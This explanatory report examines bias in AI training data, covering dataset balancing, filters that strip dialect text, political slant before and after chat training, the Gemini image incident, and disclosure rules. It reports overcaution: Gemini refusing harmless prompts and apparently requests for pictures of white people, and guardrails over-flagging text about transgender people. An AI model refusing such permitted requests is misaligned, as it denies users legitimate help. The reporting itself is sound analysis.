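After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the model's outputs still revealed a good deal. This is probably because pictures contain things nobody has labelled. If children often appear in cooking pictures, a model can learn to associate children with cooking. Children also appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection, so the model will predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook.

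On COCO, balancing made guesses of gender from the model's outputs 7 points less accurate. But it meant discarding nearly three quarters of the pictures, and the model became much worse at recognising objects. Wang and colleagues had more success when they changed the training to penalise the model whenever another network could detect gender in the model's internal representation of a picture. Without any balancing, this cut amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, with a small loss of accuracy.

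Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind later got better results from balancing at a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions, typically on a billion examples each. They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias means that a group's overall share differs from a chosen target, as when 80% of pictures show only men and the target is half. Association bias means that an attribute, such as an occupation, appears with one group more than another. Their algorithm reduced both by dropping about a tenth of the data.

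They also tested balancing on SigLIP, a newer model of the same type. They showed it one photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. Balancing reduced the largest gap between the sexes for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of test pictures, from 38.2 to 33.7 on a second and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. At least 70% of the gap remained each time, and the team called balancing "insufficient" for fair behaviour.

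Representation bias depended mostly on the data used at the end of training, and balancing the final 10% was enough to change it. Association bias depended on the total time the model had trained on balanced data. A developer who balances only the last stage of training could therefore change who appears by default but have little effect on who appears as a nurse.

The team also could not balance the data for everything that might matter. A model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. When the researchers also balanced proxies like machinery, representation bias fell but association bias got worse, probably because the algorithm could not meet all the constraints at once.

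### What filters take out

Cleaning a dataset can also make it less balanced. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million web documents created by Google researchers to train language models. The Google researchers had removed every page containing a word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list, using a classifier to assign each document to a dialect. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Less than a third of the removed documents were in clusters with largely sexual content. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

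*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that African American English was still scarce in 12 open collections of training text. It appeared in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, excluding one collection limited to educational text. Most of the 16 filters tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English.

Their work also casts doubt on the 42% figure from Dodge and colleagues, who relied on the same classifier. Three native speakers read a sample of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the sample, and in only 23% of the documents where the classifier was most confident. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% therefore describes pages with a certain vocabulary better than it describes everyday speech.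 The direction of the finding still holds, because the word list reduced every grammatical feature of the dialect that Deas and colleagues measured.

Quality was also a problem, because some of the text that looked genuine came from rap lyrics or companies' social media accounts. The annotators' ratings suggested that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to generate, though they often disagreed about which ones. Doubling the weight of this material would raise the dialect's share of the training data, but the model would partly learn a caricature of the dialect.

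Different filters affect different groups of people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of web text and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. A list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter, which keeps pages resembling a reference collection, removed 33.1% for Western women and 44.6% for Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters affect women most, but this is mainly true of the word lists and toxicity classifiers, which removed far less text than the quality filters did.

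Some developers filter again after training, using guardrails, which are models that block unsafe requests and answers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four data filters and three guardrails. Among sentences that at least one data filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This is not a typical error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many cases on which the systems disagreed. A company could lose some of the benefit of balancing its training data if its guardrail then blocked answers about the same people.

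### Balanced compared with what?

Whether a group is underrepresented depends on the target it is compared with. Deas and colleagues compared their collections with the US population, which is reasonable for an American dialect but less obviously right for a product used worldwide.

The choice of target can make a large difference. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages came from computers in the United States. India supplied 3.4% as many pages as the US and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures are rough because websites often rent servers abroad. C4 would need far more Indian and Nigerian text to represent the world's English speakers, but perhaps only a little more to represent the customers of a company that sells mostly to Americans. Giving every country an equal share would require as much text from Malta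 as from India.

Developers of image models must also decide what balance to aim for. If 90% of the nurses in a country are women, a dataset that accurately reflects the workforce will teach the model to draw a woman nearly every time it is asked for a nurse. Using equal numbers of men and women avoids the stereotype but misrepresents the workforce. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues let the developer set the target proportion, since no algorithm can choose it.

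### Does political slant come from the data?

Political views raise the same question about targets, and also the question of whether a chatbot's slant comes from its pretraining text or from what its developer does afterwards.

Pretraining text can give a model a political slant. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further pretraining on six collections of similar size, each made up of left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist text from news sites or Reddit. They then scored each model on the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with scales from −10 to 10. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where negative scores are liberal.

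Because the researchers varied only the text, this is good evidence that text can cause a political shift, but most shifts were small. News articles moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes. The slant also had modest effects on other tasks. The RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 at detecting hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the one trained on right-leaning posts. For hate speech against white people, the scores were 85.1 and 86.9.

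Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the text that developers used to train three open model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining data, where only about 5% of documents leaned either way, and 6.3 to 1 in a set of example answers used for later training. Across eight policy issues, the positions in a dataset correlated with those of the model trained on it at an average of 0.88.

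Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the text caused the positions. The pretraining datasets are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's answers would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on.

Other researchers have compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with the chat versions developers make from them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked both versions of three models policy questions from a large US survey. The base models were mostly near the political centre, while all three chat versions were near the average strong Democrat. The base models in *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) were also roughly neutral, and the chat versions were further left.

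Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern in international disputes. They gave seven pairs of models short accounts of clashes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was neutral about China, but the chat version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1. Later training moved six of the seven models in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. With only seven models, though, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance one time in eight, and Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

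These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of later training, because base models often continue a prompt instead of answering it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that the resulting noise could hide an existing slant. Suppose a base model responds to only one question in five, giving the left-leaning answer 80% of the time, and answers the rest at random. It will give left-leaning answers 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56% of the time and look almost neutral. If later training only taught it to respond to every question, the figure would rise to 80% without any change in its leaning.

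Noise probably doesn't fully explain the base models' results. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped one base model that always picked the first answer, and the other three mostly gave the same answers when the order changed. Qwen's base model put nearly all of its probability on the two permitted answers. But Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences their test does not reveal.

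The evidence best fits a mixed account, in which pretraining gives a model a weak and inconsistent leaning that later training strengthens or sometimes replaces. The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* overstates the distinction, because later training also uses data, and in Ceron and colleagues' study this data was the most lopsided. These comparisons used open models, mostly much smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude. If the pattern also holds for commercial chatbots, a company could balance the politics of its pretraining text perfectly and still release a slanted product.

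### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's attempt to correct for skewed data went wrong. Its researchers had already found stereotypes in pictures generated by Imagen. When Google used Imagen 2 to let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, it tuned the feature to show a range of people.

Gemini soon produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings for users, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that it also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused Gemini's generation of all pictures of people about three weeks after the launch, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation.

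In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't describe the tuning, so it's unclear whether Google had retrained the model, added instructions to users' requests or done both.

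The first fault was that Google corrected the overall shares of ethnic groups without making the correction depend enough on the request. Many mixes of people are reasonable in pictures of someone walking a dog. But the historical record largely determines what a German soldier in 1943 should look like, and a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's own examples, has already specified the person's race. Balancing the original training data would not necessarily have avoided this fault, because a dataset that showed every ethnic group equally often in every setting would show as many Black Vikings as white ones.

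A test that only measured how varied the pictures were would have missed the problem, and might have counted it as progress. Google also needed to test requests for which varied pictures were wrong. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the errors were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024), and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing. These promises were about procedure and did not include a maximum error rate.

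### What a company can promise about balance

A company can promise and deliver a set amount of data for each group, such as 1,000 hours of speech in each of 12 accents, and an outsider with access to the data could check it. Such a promise is most valuable where the model does badly because its training data contains very little from a group, as with a dialect that is almost absent from the web. The company would still need to say where the recordings came from, since 1,000 hours of actors reading scripts in a studio won't teach a speech recogniser much about conversation in a busy kitchen.

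No company can balance its training data across every group and context. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands and 100 occupations make 6,000 combinations. At 1,000 pictures each, an image generator would need 6 million pictures, and adding ten kinds of setting would raise that to 60 million. Some combinations are so rare that the pictures don't exist. Nor can a company balance features that have no label, such as the children in the cooking photographs. It therefore has to choose which groups and contexts to balance, and it should publish its choice.

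A company cannot promise that a balanced dataset will produce equal results. If it wants to commit to fairness, it needs to limit how much the finished product's results can differ between groups and set a minimum standard for every group. Balancing the data is then one way to meet those targets. If that fails, the company can try others, such as changing the training method or the filters.

For political text, even the right proportions aren't obvious. A developer could aim for equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents, or match the vote shares in a recent election, but it would have to decide which country's election to use and what to do about views that hardly anyone holds. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal numbers, because giving every opinion the same opportunity could extend to defences of Nazism. They want developers to document what is in the data, so that others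 can trace a model's behaviour back to it.

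## Can outsiders check what is in the training data?

Outsiders usually can't check whether a commercial model's training data is balanced, because few developers publish its composition. Many now name some of their sources, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine developers that don't publish a summary of their training data. But a list of sources rarely shows how much of the data comes from each language, group of people or political viewpoint.

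### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose about them. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced three editions since 2023. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports, received seven, and wrote the other six themselves from public information. Microsoft declined to take part.

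Two members of the team separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could respond. The average score rose by almost 10 points, mostly because companies clarified or added to their disclosures.

A company earns a point for disclosing something, whatever the facts are. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned five of its points by stating that it doesn't train on customers' data and had not acquired new data from human workers.

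The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Twenty of the indicators concern data. Twelve cover how the company acquired the data and three cover how it was processed. The other five cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of domains (such as news or computer code), whether any outside party has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to assemble the same data.

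| | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

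(Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the totals in the table fit their average.)

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned their only point for data properties by disclosing the size of their data. Writer disclosed the size and one other property. So at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed their mix of languages, and the same is true of domains. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points for data acquisition but none for properties, so a company can disclose its sources and still reveal little about the mix.

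None of the 20 indicators covers demographic or political composition. The closest is the one on domains, for which IBM reported that "News and Politics" made up 10% of its documents. That figure doesn't show whether the political articles leaned left or right. A company could score 100 on the index without publishing how often its data mentions women or which party its news sources favour.

### What IBM's figures reveal

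IBM's language figures are the most informative example. English made up 80% of the non-code documents, French 2.3%, Korean 0.20% and Arabic 0.19%. IBM also lists the 12 languages its filters keep. Hindi is not among them, which would matter to a customer in India.

But IBM counted the documents before deciding how heavily to sample each dataset. English documents outnumber Arabic ones by about 421 to 1 in these figures. If IBM then sampled languages by the method described in the previous section, with α = 0.3, the ratio in training would be only about 6 to 1. The model learns from the mix after sampling, and the published percentages are compatible with either ratio.

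The index also requires companies to disclose a language only if it makes up at least 1% of the data. IBM volunteered its figures for Korean and Arabic, but another company could earn the same point without mentioning them. Languages below the threshold are more likely to have too little data than those above it.

### Are companies disclosing less than before?

The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the change. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, derived 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones. They deliberately made some stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but must now list the abilities it specifically trained for.

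The set of companies also changed. The four that the team scored for the first time got between 14 and 32 points, which pulled the average down. The number of companies that wrote their own reports fell from 14 to 7. Such reports score about twice as high as those the team writes, partly because a company can include facts that outsiders could not have found.

Wan and colleagues scored nine companies in both years and give both scores for all but AI21 Labs. The average for the other eight fell from about 53 to 47, a drop one-third the size of the headline one. The stricter indicators may account for some of this smaller drop.

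Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

Wan and colleagues expected new European rules to raise scores for training data in the 2026 edition. That edition had not been published by early December 2026.

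### What the European Union requires

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply, but regulators could not enforce it until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

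Developers fill in a form written by the European Commission. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three parts. The first covers the model and the general type and amount of data. The second covers the sources, including public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data. The third covers how the developer respected limits on text mining and removed illegal content.

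The European Commission designed the form to help people exercise their legal rights, and its *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as the example. The form is much less suited to checking balance, such as the share of text in each dialect, than to checking whether a developer used a particular novel. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique from the digital policy group Open Future, objects that the Commission accepts broad ranges instead of exact figures for size and composition.

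The ranges are very broad. For images, a developer can tick a box for "1 million to 1 billion". If 1% of the images showed people in wheelchairs, that could mean anywhere from 10,000 to 10 million images, and outsiders could work out even that much only if the developer published the percentage.

### Three Microsoft models

In the *MAI Code 1 Flash Data Card*, which covers a model for writing software, Microsoft ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens". Under types of content, it listed code, academic documents, maths and science pages, books, knowledge sources and the general web, along with material for later training. The list doesn't include the share of each type, so a reader can't tell whether books supplied 1% of the text or 30%.

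Image generators are a more important test because of the risk of stereotyping. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) is dated the day the model was released. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded it C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. According to the lab's *MAI-Image-2* (2026), Microsoft answered some key questions only in general terms. The lab scored the summary at 45% for completeness on public datasets and 17% on data processing.

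A reader would struggle to judge from answers like these how balanced the data is. Even a summary with a top grade might not be enough, because the lab grades summaries on clarity, completeness and how well people can use them to enforce their rights. A summary could list every source of pictures and still not show how many of the doctors pictured are women.

The older MAI-Image-1 is even harder to check. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the AI Accountability Lab, lists no summary for it and does not include it among the models that should have one.

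### Has the European rule worked?

The rule has produced far more documents. Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries in January 2026. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The lab had found 39 by early August, when enforcement began, and 80 by December, including some from each of those three companies. The timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered.

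The lab still couldn't find summaries for 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, are legally required to have them. They include several of IBM's Granite 4 models and Writer's Palmyra X5, although Writer came second in the transparency index for that model.

The content of the summaries has improved less than the number published. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers named well-known collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of the web, without giving the version. No developer had said which websites it crawled, although the form asks for domains. The form itself may be part of the problem. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, noted that developers must list the top 10% of domains, but that it was unclear whether this applied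 to each type of content or to all of it together.

These omissions matter for fairness as well as copyright. If a developer names the exact version of a public collection, outsiders can download it and measure its mix of languages, dialects or political leanings, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. The developer's filters would still change the mix, but the developer can publish those too. IBM released the recipe it used to filter its web data so that anyone can recreate that part of the dataset.

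Regulators have so far concentrated on other matters. In August 2026 the European Commission asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the form, how they comply with copyright rules (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A Commission spokesman said the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)).

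### What California requires

California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover, among other things, the datasets' sources or owners, the types of data, whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also give the number of data points, but a general range is enough.

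The law covers systems released since January 2022, but it doesn't require developers to disclose what share of their data represents each language, demographic group or political viewpoint. A company could therefore comply without revealing whether its data was balanced.

### Do the reasons for secrecy apply to aggregate figures?

Developers and outside researchers give three main reasons for keeping training data secret. All three are stronger reasons to withhold source lists and complete recipes than to withhold the aggregate figures needed for a fairness check, such as hours of speech by accent or the share of text in each dialect.

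Competition is the most common reason for withholding this information. Anthropic said it withholds information on 27 of the index's 100 indicators "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This is a fair argument about exact sampling proportions, because developers spend a lot of money finding a mix that works and a rival could copy it. The argument is much weaker for small groups' share of the data. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning whether Swahili made up 0.02% or 0.2% of a dataset, but a company planning a product for Kenya would learn a great deal.

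IBM treats openness about its training data as a selling point. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, one of its researchers summed up the pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made." But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have more reason than ordinary chatbot users to ask about data. Its example shows that disclosure is possible, but not that OpenAI or Google could do the same without any disadvantage.

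Copyright lawsuits are another likely reason for developers' silence, though this suggestion comes from Wan and colleagues, not the companies. Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, so lawyers have an obvious reason to advise against disclosure. But a plaintiff needs to show that a developer copied particular works, and the proportion of text in African American English doesn't help with that. Figures on types of source carry more risk. If a developer disclosed that books made up 5% of 10 trillion tokens, and a typical book has 100,000 tokens, anyone could work out that it had used the equivalent of about 5 million books and ask where it got them. A developer worried about this could publish shares by language and group but not by type of source.

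Google says it withholds details of its training data for security reasons. It cites data poisoning, in which an attacker tries to change how a model behaves by planting text where they expect a developer to collect it. Knowing which websites Google collects, and when, would help an attacker. Aggregate figures, such as each language's share of the text, would be much less useful, although they could show which languages have so little text that a few planted pages might have an effect.

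A better objection to publishing demographic and political figures is that they may be wrong. Few web pages state their author's race or politics, so a developer would have to infer them with a classifier, which could be as unreliable as the one that Deas and colleagues checked for African American English. The resulting figures could mislead people about how well the developer had represented a group, and labelling people in photographs by race also raises privacy problems. The developer would also need to publish the classifier's error rates and let someone else check a sample.

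An outsider can do that check without the developer making its data public. IBM gave an outside auditor, Schellman, access to its training data when it sought certification for how it manages AI. A developer could have an auditor count languages, dialects or political leanings in the final training mix under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the totals. The auditor would have to measure the data after filtering and sampling, or its figures would have the same weakness as IBM's.

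## When does political neutrality conflict with candour?

Political neutrality conflicts with candour when an accurate answer suits one side better than the other. Candour means saying plainly what the evidence supports, or answering the question asked, even if one side dislikes the answer. Developers promise both neutrality and candour, and on most questions a chatbot can deliver both. On harder questions, whether it can do so depends largely on what the developer means by "neutral", a word with at least four meanings.

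### What the developers promise

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." OpenAI had earlier removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from its proposals for US policy on AI, and a spokesperson said the company was streamlining the document, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*.

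The details are in the Model Spec. In the edition of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) counted leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics as forbidden ways of steering users. Models were to be objective by default, which meant different things for different questions:

- On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance.
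- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, it should say clearly that they are wrong.
- Where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, it should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality".

OpenAI published a rewritten edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the guidance as reorganised around five values, of which honesty and human agency matter most for politics. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as including truthfulness about what the model knows and is unsure of, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Objectivity is still a strong default, as 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,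 compared the new Spec with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older examples are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

Users can change a default, but only explicitly. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A chatbot should not, for example, start giving conservative answers because it has guessed that the user is conservative.

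In the 2025 edition, OpenAI also let outside software developers change the default. One example was a chatbot instructed by a developer to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the person using it might not know about the instruction. But in ChatGPT, OpenAI barred other companies' customisation from introducing biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Anthropic similarly exempts customers who build on Claude through its programming interface. The neutrality promises therefore cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products, and someone who uses the same model inside another company's app may get deliberately partisan answers.

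According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, stay factually accurate, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If asked, it should also make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise. Anthropic includes these aims in Claude's system prompt and, in training, rewards answers that fit a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is that it is not Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives.

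Under Claude's constitution, Claude should generally keep its opinions to itself where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if some people will not welcome it.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted to remove bias, make Llama refuse less often on debated topics and have it explain both sides of contentious issues. Google's guidelines for Gemini favour giving several perspectives on subjective topics, unless the user asks for a particular one. xAI says it wants its chatbot, Grok, to seek the truth, which is closer to a promise of candour than of neutrality.

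An aim like xAI's is hard to apply to questions that have no factual answer. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who controls xAI, apologised for "this idiotic response", and the next day a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. Seeking the truth doesn't settle which threat is biggest, and in practice Musk decided which answer was unacceptable.

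OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) directly acknowledges a trade-off in which too much caution can limit exploration and too much opinion can feel like overreach. In its first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) had already written that rules "simply aren't the right tool" for deciding how a model should approach controversial topics. By 2025 it also accepted that its principle could be controversial, since a model might stay neutral on something that users consider morally wrong. Anthropic's post on political bias concedes that nobody agrees on how to define or measure such bias. This lack of agreement is a problem for anyone testing Claude, but acknowledging it is not the same as admitting that neutrality can reduce candour.

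### Four things called neutrality

The promises mix four ideas, and a chatbot can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

- **Giving no opinion** means that the chatbot does not say which policy, party or candidate it prefers.
- **Both-sides coverage** means that it presents more than one position within a single answer.
- **Even-handedness** means that it answers matching requests from opposing sides with equal help, depth and quality.
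- **Landing in the political middle** means that its answers, taken together, place it halfway between left and right.

Anthropic scores even-handedness and both-sides coverage separately because a chatbot can show one without the other. If one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another asks for one against them, a chatbot that writes two equally good, entirely one-sided essays is even-handed but gives no both-sides coverage. If it adds a paragraph of objections to only one essay, it gives more both-sides coverage but is no longer even-handed.

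Aiming for the political middle conflicts most sharply with candour. Suppose two parties disagree about ten factual questions, and good evidence supports party A on seven and party B on three. A chatbot that reports the evidence accurately will agree with party A on those seven. To agree with each party equally often, it would have to answer two of those seven wrongly. An even-handed chatbot would apply the same standard of evidence to all ten questions and accept that it looks closer to party A. Anthropic's trait of not being identifiable as conservative or liberal is therefore risky if Claude applies it to facts as well as opinions, because a reader who saw all ten answers might well guess that Claude supported party A.

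The political middle also depends on the country. Public health insurance for everyone is a left-wing proposal in the United States but the settled position of most conservative parties in Europe. A chatbot in the middle of American politics would look right-wing to many people elsewhere.

### Four test cases

The table shows what each kind of neutrality would ask of a chatbot in four situations.

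| | Giving no opinion | Both-sides coverage | Even-handedness | Political middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is climate change caused by human activity? | Allows a plain "yes", which reports a finding | Presents doubters' views as well | Same answer whoever asks | "Partly", which is misleading |
| Should taxes rise for the wealthy? | No recommendation | Arguments for and against | Equally good essays for either side | A small increase |
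| Our country is being invaded. Why not use the military? | No view on the policy | Adds the opposing account | Corrects errors by one standard | Accepts half the premise |
| Which candidate should I vote for? One name only. | Declines to choose | Compares both | Treats both sides' supporters alike | No such answer exists |

Political neutrality can conflict with candour when parties disagree on a factual question. For example, scientists have established that human activity is the main cause of recent climate change, but politicians in some countries dispute it. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to emphasise the best-supported position on factual questions and also to "fairly describe significant views" on topics with multiple perspectives. A chatbot that devoted half its answer to the doubters' views could follow the second instruction but would break the first.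 Anthropic requires Claude to be accurate and also wants nobody to be able to guess its politics, and these aims can conflict in the same way.

Both companies can resolve the conflict by deciding whose disagreement counts. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and climate scientists do have an empirical consensus. If the test were consensus among politicians, a party could turn any established fact into an open question by denying it. Economists, however, disagree about how many jobs a given rise in the minimum wage would eliminate, so a candid answer would describe both sets of findings and would also be neutral.

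OpenAI's sample answer to a value question, about taxing the wealthy, gave one paragraph to supporters and one to opponents, and ended by noting that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and ideas of fairness. It expressed no opinion, but most of its claims were about what taxes "can", "could" or "may" do. It left out how much money a particular increase might raise and how many wealthy people left after earlier increases, though researchers have studied both.

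A more candid answer would include those estimates and then explain how the choice depends on values. Someone who cares most about public services might accept some loss of investment that someone who cares most about growth would not. This kind of answer gives the facts frankly without taking a side on values, so neutrality and candour conflict less than they seem to on many policy questions.

Political neutrality and candour can still conflict. OpenAI told the model to take no stance on moral questions in general but to condemn fundamental violations of human rights. Opponents of abortion believe it violates a fundamental right to life, while supporters of abortion rights believe that banning it violates a woman's fundamental rights. A chatbot that takes no stance on abortion implicitly treats it as unlike slavery, a judgement that committed people on both sides would reject. Taking no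 stance may still be the best policy, but it is a moral decision that OpenAI has made on its users' behalf.

One of OpenAI's test questions includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and another begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI counts it as bias if the model amplifies the user's slant, or if it dismisses the user's viewpoint in ways that go beyond factual disagreement. The chatbot may therefore correct an error, but words like "racist" and "invaded" combine a factual claim with a judgement. A candid answer would separate the two, for example by giving the number of people who crossed the border and then noting that people disagree about whether "invasion" is a fair description.

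Anthropic's trait about not challenging people's perspectives conflicts more with candour. Suppose a user asks why crime has doubled under a new mayor, when police figures show that it fell by 5%. Any accurate answer will challenge the user's perspective. Claude could explain why many people feel that crime is rising, which would be polite and possibly true, but omitting the 5% fall would help the user stay wrong.

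Even-handed correction can also look biased. Suppose 100 questions from one side contain 10 false claims and 100 from the other contain 20. A chatbot that corrects every false claim will correct the second side twice as often. It could equalise the numbers only by ignoring half of the second side's errors or by finding fault with true statements from the first. A fair test would check whether the chatbot applied the same standard to both sides, which is much harder than counting corrections.

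OpenAI's 2025 examples give different responses to users who ask the model to choose a side. If a user asked whether the model preferred the current or the former president, it was supposed to reply that it has no personal political beliefs and offer to discuss both. But if a user insisted that they would be punished unless the model picked a side in a debate, the approved answer was to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result.

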